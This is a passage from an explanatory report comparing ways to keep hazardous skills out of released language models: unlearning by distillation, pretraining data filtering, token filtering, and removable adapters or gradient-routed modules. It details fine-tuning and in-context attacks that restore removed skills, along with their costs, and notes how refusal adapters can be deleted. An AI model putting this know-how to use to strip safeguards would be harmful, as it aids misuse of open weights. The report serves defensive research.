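$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength, which mattered little in most cases. The important setting is $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0, the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and when it is 1, nothing of the teacher is left. Distillation then repairs the damage until the student has at least 95% of the teacher's ability on the retain set. The method is called UNDO.

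More damage increased resistance but took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with compute, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

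UNDO may save less computation than it appears to. Lee and colleagues count training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, that adds about a third to the computation per step, which would raise UNDO's total from 60% to 80% of the computation for retraining to 80% to 107%. The saving on labelling is more certain, because a developer who wants to retrain without the forbidden material has to find all of it first, whereas UNDO needs only a small set of examples.

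The language models had 100 million weights and the arithmetic models had 300 million. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on a released model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the WMDP questions on biology and computer security. They had much less computing power relative to the model's size, which limited how much damage they could repair.

| $\alpha$ | General knowledge (MMLU) after repair |
|---|---|
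| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The setting that had worked well on the small models, 0.6, reduced Gemma to guessing, so Lee and colleagues used 0.25 instead. This slowed relearning on both subjects, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and lost ability, so the method no longer had the clear advantage it had shown on the small models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's pretraining. Thirty-five per cent would have been 700 billion, more than 2,000 times as many. Their explanation is plausible, since so short a repair would also be too little to rebuild a badly damaged model, but nobody seems to have published a larger replication that would confirm it.

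A later essay on the project, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, argues that a method has to damage a model considerably to have any chance against a strong attacker, and that even then the skill may survive. It concludes that getting the effect of retraining without as much computation is probably impossible until developers can build large models whose inner workings they fully understand. Xiao and colleagues' results are some evidence against this conclusion, if they hold up.

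### Paying for it before an open release

Most quick unlearning adds little protection to an open release, because it only affects people who use the file exactly as they downloaded it, and trained refusals already stop many of them. It can also make the model worse for defenders. McKinney and colleagues found that RMU and their own method caused the largest changes on any text that mentioned viruses, hacking or computer security, and some answers turned into gibberish. An election model treated the same way might be unable to help a clerk who asks how many poll workers to keep in reserve.

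Unlearning makes the most sense for a developer who was going to distil the model anyway. Companies often train a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher) because the small one is cheaper to run. A developer could keep the full election model on its own servers, suppress the disruption skill in a copy, and use that copy to teach the small model it publishes. This would take little extra work beyond unlearning the copy, which is quick. Lee and colleagues recommend this use, although the students they trained from scratch were the same size as their teachers. The developer would still have to test the student by attacking it before release.

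Distilling a model only to remove a skill is much harder to justify. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and distilling at 60% to 80% of that would cost $47 million to $62 million, plus the cost of running the teacher. That might be worthwhile if the developer has found a dangerous skill in a finished model and can't sort the original training data. A developer who hasn't started training would do better to consider leaving the material out. One who can do neither should expect the skill to come back and judge the model by what it could do unlocked, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

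## How well does it work never to teach the released model the skill?

Leaving material out of pretraining has generally resisted tampering better than adding safeguards later. An attacker can't uncover a skill the model never had, so he has to teach it. Where researchers have reported the cost of the computing needed to do this, it was less than $100, so a filtered model is protected mainly by the difficulty of finding good training material. The experiments use biology and medicine as stand-ins for adversarial reasoning.

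### The clean model has to come first

This arrangement needs two models. The general model never trains on the sensitive material, so the developer may release it. The specialist does train on that material and stays on the developer's computers. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest a similar pair for companies that don't release weights, a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users.

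The developer can save money by training the general model first, then training a copy of it further on the withheld material. An election office could then use a copy trained on how people disrupt elections, while the model released to the public stays unchanged.

Training one model on everything and then adding refusals or unlearning to make a public version doesn't work, because the public version starts from weights that contain the skill, and an attacker can bring it back. A developer whose finished model was trained on the material has to start pretraining again or use the slow distillation that Lee and colleagues tested. The general model also shouldn't train on the specialist's answers later, since they could pass on some of the skill.

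Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. They conclude that a developer could put the sensitive content back fairly efficiently, but that this would still be quite expensive for an adversary. These claims are in some tension, because an adversary who downloads the general model starts from the same weights as the developer building the specialist. The developer's advantages are a bigger budget and a ready-made collection of the documents the filter removed. That collection would be useful to an attacker too, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs, even though it covered only fairly harmless biology.

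### Sorting 400 million documents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove biology that serves as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. **A keyword list.** A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, which gave a list of about 6,000. A simple program looks for these terms in every document. About 90% of documents contain fewer than two and go straight into the training data.
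2. **A classifier.** A small model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter drops those above a chosen threshold and keeps the others.

For an election model, the list might include "ballot" and "power cut". The classifier would then have to tell a plan to cut power to a polling place from a news story about a storm on election day.

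The filter took about a day and a half on 80 chips to sort more than 400 million documents. Running the classifier took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model, because it read just the documents the keyword list had caught.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The final phase covered the last 50 billion tokens and used more instructional and specialised text. One model trained on unfiltered data. For another, a stronger filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. For a third, the final-phase filter used the classifier and removed only 4.96% of documents.

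The researchers tested the models on the WMDP biology questions, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version, in which the model never saw the options side by side and the researchers checked which answer it rated most probable. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

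### Ten thousand steps

O'Brien and colleagues' main attack fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. They ran it four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training an adapter. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout and lasted more than ten times as long as models safeguarded after pretraining with circuit-breaking, which trains adapters to scramble a model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which restores the removed knowledge in many unlearned models, quickly undid circuit-breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

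A filtered model that resists an attack may still be learning from it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. They estimate that one such attack would take about ten hours on a single H200 chip and cost $50.

A perfectly filtered model is a gapped model, which was the standard for slow recovery in the earlier invented example. Its recovery ratio is therefore one by definition, so the absolute cost of recovery matters instead. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps isn't much, because anyone who can run 100 can run thousands more for very little money. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and they think a good set of training documents could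 cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. At $20,000, the documents would cost 400 times as much as the computing. They add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

Filtering didn't always work better than circuit-breaking. Circuit-breaking was more resistant when the attacker put 16 worked questions and answers in the prompt. It was also the better defence on multiple-choice questions when the attacker altered the model's activations directly. The second attack failed on the harder version of the test, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it helped the model guess rather than recall biology. Models with both defences resisted these two attacks better than models with filtering alone.

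Researchers tried to improve on filtering by also teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the documents used to build the keyword list, with subtle errors in one set and obvious errors in the other. Training on these sets often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them, perhaps because text that merely resembled biology made the models better at guessing.

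### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit-breaking prevented models from using the abstract this way, because it disrupts their handling of the subject even when the information comes from the prompt. But none of the defences, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

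O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it himself, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring when the passage doesn't state the answer and the model has to work it out. For example, a saboteur might give a filtered model a county's published procedures and a public list of election threats, and ask how the threats apply to the procedures. The biology questions don't test whether a filtered model can do that kind of reasoning.

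The same ability could be useful to a company that keeps its model private. The company could give trusted users a database of the withheld documents and let the filtered model consult it. An election office would then get its specialist model by connecting the general model to this database, without training a second set of weights, though the database would still need protecting.

### Filtering words instead of documents

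A harmless document may contain a few sensitive sentences, and dropping the whole document wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They either hid the sensitive tokens from the model or let it read them without training it to predict them. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

Hiding the tokens worked best. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one response to a health question included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

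The advantage under attack was smaller. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. With hidden tokens, this took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, the unlearning method, but with document filtering it took only 1.5 times as much. The 1.5-fold advantage is far below the tenfold one O'Brien and colleagues found, though they used a different test and compared filtering with a different defence.

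A filtered model may also have to refuse questions on the filtered subject. After refusal training, models filtered by hiding tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer who plans to add refusals might therefore prefer to filter tokens rather than documents.

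**Labelling mistakes can undo much of the benefit of filtering.** Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. When they flipped more labels at random, filtering became much less effective, and the first few extra errors did the most harm. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then gets worse at everything and must be larger to make up for it.

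It is also hard to tell in advance which filter will work. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) tested classifiers that look for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On test documents written by a language model, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, slightly ahead of a small fine-tuned classifier. Yet when they used Sonnet as a second check after the small classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on the unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

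The small classifier did better by itself. It lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%, so it removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss on harmless tests. Chen and colleagues didn't test how the filtered model held up against fine-tuning.

### Making the subject harder to learn

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of the training data and used documents from it to train the model against medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. Gradient difference does something similar to a finished model, but *DETER* did it throughout pretraining.

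They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many thousands of tokens this took.

| Defence | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170 | 170 | 160 | 150 |
| Token filtering | 160 | 180 | 180 | 230 |
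| Document filtering with suppression | 390 | 470 | 1,580 | 2,090 |

At the largest model size, the attacker had to use about 20 times as much text against suppression as against filtering alone. A model can therefore be harder to teach than one trained without most of the material, which would put its recovery ratio above one. The suppressed model predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but it lost somewhat more ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, than the model with document filtering alone.

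The absolute figures are much less impressive. The attack on the largest document-filtered model took 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Suppression raised that to perhaps 20 novels, which a modern chip could probably process in under a minute. Every model in the table eventually reached the unfiltered model's level.

O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood training on 3,000 times as much text as it took to undo document filtering here. Much of the difference probably comes from the target the retrained models had to reach. A model may get much better at predicting medical papers just by learning how they are written, whereas answering exam questions requires particular facts. The target for predicting medical papers may also have been low, because the unfiltered model that set it was small and trained mostly on educational web pages. A plan for disrupting an election would have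 to be correct as well as sound right, so the exam questions are probably the better guide, though neither test measures planning.

### Filtered models already in use

Some companies filter the training data for their large language models but publish little about it. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for gpt-oss, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the big laboratories are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Outsiders can't tell how much the filtering achieved without an unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison.

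Models of genomes and proteins, which train on biological sequences much as chatbots train on text, offer better tests because developers usually release their weights and often filter their data. Evo 2, a released genome model, never trained on viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tried to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning the model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that sequences from 110 human-infecting viruses were enough to recover some of it, and says that filtering slows adversaries down but doesn't block them.

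*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) measured how well fine-tuning on some viruses carries over to others. The 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 was fine-tuned on all but one species in a group of closely related viruses. Within 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours on one H100 chip, it predicted the missing species about as well as harmless sequences from its original training data. Fine-tuning helped less with more distant relatives. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 20% on a group left out of the fine-tuning. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

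A model may still have some of the skill after its training data has been filtered to leave it out. Wei and colleagues tested how well Evo 2 could rank mutations by their effects on viral proteins, where a correlation of 0 would mean no ability and 1 a perfect ranking. The model's own predictions scored 0.034, and 2,000 steps of fine-tuning raised that to 0.164. Without changing the weights, they then fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activations, using 5,600 measured mutations. On a slightly smaller set of tests, this scored 0.159, similar to a protein model that had trained on viruses. Evo 2 had learned less about viruses because of the filtering, but its general knowledge of biology still contained useful signals. Wei and colleagues stress that all these correlations are modest and don't show that the model poses a real threat.

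Researchers had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with the filtered one, so they couldn't say exactly how much ability filtering had removed. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own protein models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of viral mutations. The filtered ones gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. By this measure, filtering was selective and was more effective in larger models.

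It was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-weight model on the withheld proteins brought back almost all of the lost performance for $47 to $79. By a common rule of thumb, that is at most 0.4% of the computation used to pretrain the model. The cost was about three to six times as high as for a model with 650 million weights, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it rose in proportion to size, a trillion-weight model would cost about $26,000. (That is a long way to extrapolate, and from proteins rather than text.)

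Training the filtered model only on permitted data, in this case measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, also raised its score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. An attacker may therefore recover part of a filtered skill from material that nobody thought to withhold.

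These costs don't include finding the data, which is easy for proteins because most of the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous sequences, since their models needed examples from a particular family of viruses to predict that family well. But a developer can do little to restrict access to public accounts of how people have disrupted elections.

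### Paying for separate models

If the developer trains every version from scratch, it needs one training run for each set of permitted skills. Controlling election disruption, fraud and supply-chain sabotage separately, for example, would take eight runs, because three skills can be present or absent in eight combinations. At GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million each, those runs would cost $624 million.

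Branching reduces this to one full training run for the clean general model and then seven shorter runs, each adding one or more skills to a copy. The developer still has to store, test and update eight large models. Adapters and removable modules approximate separate models with fewer resources, because users with different permissions can share most of the weights.

The developer also has to decide what to leave out of the training data before the expensive training run begins. If testers later find that the general model can plan election sabotage, updating the filter to catch the missed documents won't change that model, and a clean replacement requires another full run. An overly broad filter also removes material that users need. A county that downloads the general model might get little help with protecting polling places because the filter misclassified security manuals as instructions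 for attacking them.

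## Can the skill be kept in an adapter or module that is held back?

A developer who can't afford eight separate models can put each sensitive skill in a small set of weights that attaches to one shared model, and publish only the shared model. In experiments so far, the shared model has resisted tampering about as well as a model trained on filtered data, provided that it learnt little of the skill itself. The main experiments used predicting text on technical subjects such as virology as a stand-in for adversarial reasoning, and the largest model had only 5 billion weights.

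### How an adapter changes a model

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes such a matrix $W$, trains two much thinner matrices, and adds their product to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ turns $m$ numbers into $n$, then $A$ turns the $m$ numbers into $r$, and $B$ turns those $r$ into $n$. The developer chooses $r$, the rank of the change. A small $r$ limits what the adapter can do but reduces the number of weights it needs, since it has $r(m+n)$ weights and $W$ has $m \times n$.

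Roland and colleagues trained adapters for a model with 800 million weights and 24 layers. In each layer they adapted the two largest matrices, which convert 1,600 numbers to 6,400 and back. At a rank of 128, the adapter needs 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) = 1,024,000 weights for each matrix, a tenth of the matrix's own 10.24 million. For two matrices in each of 24 layers, the adapter needs 49.2 million weights, which is about 6% of the model and takes up 98 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

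A service can attach this file for the election office's requests and leave it off for all other requests. The developer can also add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, which produces an ordinary-looking model with nothing to detach.

### Adding a skill or adding a refusal

Deleting an adapter takes the model back to $W$, so the protection depends on what $W$ could already do.

| | Adapter that adds the skill | Adapter that adds a refusal |
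|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Never learnt to plan election disruption | Can plan election disruption |
| With the adapter | Plans for the election office | Refuses |
| Without the adapter | Can't plan it | Plans for anyone |

If a model's refusals depend on a separate adapter, anyone who downloads the model can remove them in a few seconds by deleting the adapter. The circuit-breaking method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering also works through an adapter, so it has the same weakness. Merging the adapter into the weights prevents deletion, but an attacker can still remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

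An adapter can also appear to add a skill when it mostly draws on one the shared model already has. If the shared model was pretrained on text about election sabotage, an attacker could train a replacement for the withheld adapter for very little money. The shared model therefore has to lack the skill before the adapter is trained, as it does when the skill is kept in a separate specialist model.

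*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) states this limit. The method adds 151 million private weights to the 30 billion in Qwen3, a public model, and trains only the private ones. It guarantees that the private weights don't run for a user without permission, but the guarantee doesn't cover skills already in the public weights. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has compromised the computer that checks permissions. Keeping the private weights in the model file behind such a check is a deployment-level control, so a thief who took the file would have them too. For an open release, theSkill is protected only if the private weights are left out of the file.

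### Sending each subject to its own module

Adapters are added after pretraining. An alternative is to train on everything at once while controlling which weights learn from which text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that blocks or weakens parts of the gradient, depending on the text, so that each example mainly changes the weights chosen for it.

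In one test, Cloud and colleagues set out to remove a small language model's knowledge of forests. They added neurons to some of its layers and trained it from scratch on children's stories, steering what it learnt from forest stories mainly into those neurons. Then they deleted the neurons and repaired the slight damage with a few steps of training on other stories.

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, does this for several subjects in one training run:

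1. **Label the text.** Each passage belongs either to the general collection or to one sensitive subject.
2. **Build the network.** Every layer keeps its normal processing block, which is part of the core, and gains one small module for each subject.
3. **Train on general text.** The core makes the predictions and learns from them. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module also takes part, so that the core gets used to working with or without modules.
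4. **Train on sensitive text.** The core and the module for that subject make the predictions together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns only some of the time.
5. **Delete modules.** The developer removes those that the recipient shouldn't have.

At each of these layers, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the core block, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 for a module in use and 0 for one that is off or deleted. For an election model, a report on how someone sabotaged a vote would pass through the core and the election module, and the module would do most of the learning.

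Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from sensitive text. In the 800-million-weight experiment, they were frozen for only about half of the sensitive batches. The general weights therefore also trained on virology papers, and the method relies on the module learning most of what is specific to those papers.

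### What a compute ratio of 0.6 means

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They train a baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. They fit a smooth curve to those measurements, then use it to find how much training the baseline needed to reach any given loss. For a model $M$ and subject $i$,

$$\text{CR}(M,i)=\frac{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M,i)\big)}{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(\text{baseline},i)\big)}.$$

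Here $\ell$ is a model's final loss on the subject, and $L_i^{-1}$ converts a loss into the number of steps the baseline took to reach it.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology is 2.60 after 6,000 steps and 2.47 at the end (these numbers are invented). If a model with its virology module deleted has a loss of 2.60, its compute ratio is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. Its loss is only about 5% above the baseline's final loss, because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later on. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean the model has kept 60% of its skill in virology.

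A model trained without a subject still scores well above zero on it. In an experiment with children's stories, models trained without certain topics, such as alien encounters, scored 0.78 on stories about them. Much of what the baseline learns from a story about aliens, including grammar and how characters talk, is also in other stories. Virology papers likewise consist largely of ordinary English and scientific conventions. When Roland and colleagues deleted the virology module, the loss on a sentence about a dormant herpes virus rose for terms such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly at all for grammatical words.

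A model could likewise predict most of the words in an election sabotage plan without being able to write a good one, so the useful comparison is with a filtered model of the same size.

### Stories, then virology

The stories experiment gives the most complete figures. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million weights on 2 million short stories sorted by topic. Four of the 48 topics had their own modules. To attack each model, they fine-tuned it for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic.

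| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, a new model for each version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters on a clean model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Maximum-entropy unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM performs close to filtering on every measure. The adapters have the lowest scores on the removed topics, but they also do worse on general stories, so part of their apparent advantage probably comes from a weaker shared model. Unlearning seems tolerable before the attack, but the attack restores nearly all of the model's ability on the removed topics.

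Isolation depends heavily on how often the core learns from sensitive text. When it never did, removed topics scored 0.69 before the attack and 0.78 after it. When it always did, they scored 0.89 and 0.97, so deleting the modules gave almost no protection against an attacker. General performance, however, was 0.90 when the core never learned from sensitive text and 0.97 when it always did. A developer can therefore get better isolation by accepting somewhat worse general performance, but has to choose the balance before pretraining.

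For the more realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each GRAM module had 49.2 million weights, the same number as an adapter. They compared five versions of the model, one with none of the sensitive subjects and four with one each.

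GRAM and the adapters again performed about as well as filtering on general text, the subjects they kept, and those they removed. They also resisted attack about as well as filtering, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed the unlearning. Filtering needed five full training runs to make the five versions, while GRAM and the adapters each took the computation of one run and added at most 10% to the active weights in the processing blocks.

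For each removed subject, the attacker had 512 passages, or 1.3% of the text the developer had used to teach that subject. He could train on them up to 200 times, and the researchers kept his best result. The test doesn't measure how well an attacker would do with more varied text. Someone who downloaded a few thousand virology papers could teach the core much of what the developer had reserved for the module.

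### Several modules at once

An election office might need to plan for both ballot fraud and attacks on its suppliers, so a developer with a separate module for each would want to switch on both. GRAM allowed this even though it had never trained with all its modules on. Its virology score was about the same with all four modules on as with only the virology module on. When Roland and colleagues added four adapters together instead, performance fell on every subject.

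A single GRAM run with four modules yields 16 versions of the model, because each module can be on or off. Adapters can do the same in principle, but a developer might have to train another adapter for each combination that customers need.

The form of the removable part seems to matter less than how the developer trained it. In a test on models with 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters. Separately, they added small GRAM-style modules to a clean model in place of adapters. Neither change made much difference. They don't know why GRAM's parts combine better. They caution that their setting suited adapters, since each adapter had only a small amount of text to learn. An adapter might not have room for a skill that takes far more text to teach.

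### Larger models, the same small attack

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data along with the model. They removed every subject except virology and compared GRAM and adapters with a model trained only on general text and virology. All three performed similarly at every size. As they grew, they fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects, and the attack recovered less.

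Both trends are encouraging, but the attack stayed the same size while everything else grew. The last column below is calculated from the amounts of training data Roland and colleagues report.

| Model size | Training text on each sensitive subject | Attacker's text as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million weights | 2.4 million tokens | 22% |
| 800 million | 40 million | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 250 million | 0.2% |

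Anthropic's summary concludes that getting around the protection became relatively harder and more expensive with scale. That may be true, but the attacker's collection of text stayed the same size while the developer's grew, so it fell from a fifth of the developer's to a five-hundredth. The attacker would be expected to recover less for that reason alone. A better test would let the attacker's collection grow too, or measure how much text the attacker needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

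Compute ratios also don't measure how capable a model remains after a module is deleted. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A large model with its election module deleted could therefore give a saboteur more help than a small model with the same deletion, even if it had fallen further behind its own complete version. The evidence is most limited for the largest models, because the researchers trained each version only once at 2 billion and 5 billion weights.

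### When half the labels are missing

All of this assumed correct labels, which nobody has for trillions of tokens of web text. Roland and colleagues therefore trained models with 400 million weights after removing the labels from half the data. Filtering and the adapter method treated unlabelled text as general text, so both trained the shared weights on half of the virology papers. GRAM instead used the core and all the modules on unlabelled text, and updated them all.

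| Half the labels missing | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Adapters on the filtered model | Not compared here | 0.85 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |

These scores were measured before any attack, and they reverse the usual ranking, in which filtering comes first. If a developer's filter misses many accounts of election sabotage, GRAM may confine the skill better than filtering does.

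The probable explanation is what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled papers makes the virology module good at virology. When the model trains on an unlabelled virology paper, that module is already the part best suited to it, so the module takes up most of the new learning. Cloud and colleagues saw a simple version of this in a model with 303 million weights. They steered the learning for the word "California" into a single number in the model's activations. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they hadn't steered the learning for any of those words.

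Roland and colleagues haven't confirmed that absorption explains their result. They also removed labels at random, but a real classifier's mistakes are systematic. It might catch every document that mentions sabotage but miss a study of which polling places have the longest queues. If the missed documents don't resemble the labelled ones, the module may not absorb them. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

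### A longer attack on removable biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had already tested a similar method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using labels from a real classifier. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and confined biology to a set of removable weights. Text labelled as biology could change only those weights. They switched the removable weights off when training on text labelled as something else, so the rest of the model learnt to work without them. Text with an uncertain label could change all the weights.

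Their attack continued until the model predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did, so it measures the effort needed to recover the skill better than an attack that stops at half a million tokens.

| Method | Biology text needed for full recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU unlearning | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
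| Removable weights | 92 million |

Deleting the weights worked as well as the stricter filter, and the model kept more of its general ability for the same loss of biology knowledge. However, it needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues also measured how much of the removed subject leaked from unlabelled text into the remaining weights, using models with 8 to 64 million weights, and found less leakage in the larger models.

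The attack still succeeded. A modern chip can process 92 million tokens with a model this small in minutes, and for biology the attacker could take the text from Wikipedia.

### Deleting weights or leaving them off

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) proposes a finer-grained design. It develops an idea from *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which showed that a model can store memorised passages in neurons set aside for them. Each source of text, such as a single Wikipedia article, gets its own selection of neurons, called a sink, from a large shared pool. The rest of the model trains on every source.

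Facts specific to one article collect in that article's sink, though nothing forces them there, because other articles seldom change the sink's neurons but constantly update the shared weights. Once the sink predicts a fact well, little error is left for the shared weights to learn from. Facts that appear in many articles stay in the shared weights.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on general web text and the seven Harry Potter books. With the sink for the books off, the model predicted their text only as well as a model not trained on them. It also relearnt the books at the same pace as that model when fine-tuned on part of the text. Fine-tuning reversed the effect of an ordinary unlearning method within ten steps.

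In these experiments, turning a sink off meant using the sink of the most similar source instead, which leaves the original neurons in the file. A simple formula picks each source's neurons from its name, so a downloader who knew the formula could turn the sink back on. Before an open release, the developer would have to set those neurons to zero, an option Ghosal and colleagues mention. This could have side effects when there are millions of sources, because they share neurons. In their Wikipedia model, each article used 100 of 8,000 neurons, so each neuron was shared by about 75,000 articles.

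The design is built to preserve whatever several sources support, so it suits a publisher who wants one book removed better than it suits a developer worried about sabotage. A saboteur could learn a good deal from facts that appear in dozens of harmless articles about polling places.

### From predicting text to answering questions

All the GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues chose this measure because it usually tracks performance on practical tasks, but they didn't test their models on any. Nobody has tested whether deleting a module reduces a model's ability to produce a working sabotage plan as much as it reduces its ability to predict the text of virology papers.

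Their models also never went through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If the developer trains the whole election model on conversations with election staff, the core may learn from answers the module helped produce. If it trains only the core, the modules may no longer work properly with it. Roland and colleagues say this training could strengthen or erode the separation, and Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for their method.

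GRAM hasn't been tried at the scale of leading models either. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Even so, in a July 2026 statement on open models, Anthropic mentioned this work as a possible way to make such models safer.

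*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) provides some newer evidence on later training. Its method starts from existing mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. It moves hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can delete. After 250 million tokens of fine-tuning on all the weights, deleting those experts still lowered scores on the WMDP weapons questions by 11.1 to 38.9 percentage points, with little effect on general ability. Deleting the same number of ordinary experts didn't remove the knowledge, so the drop wasn't just a result of making the model smaller.

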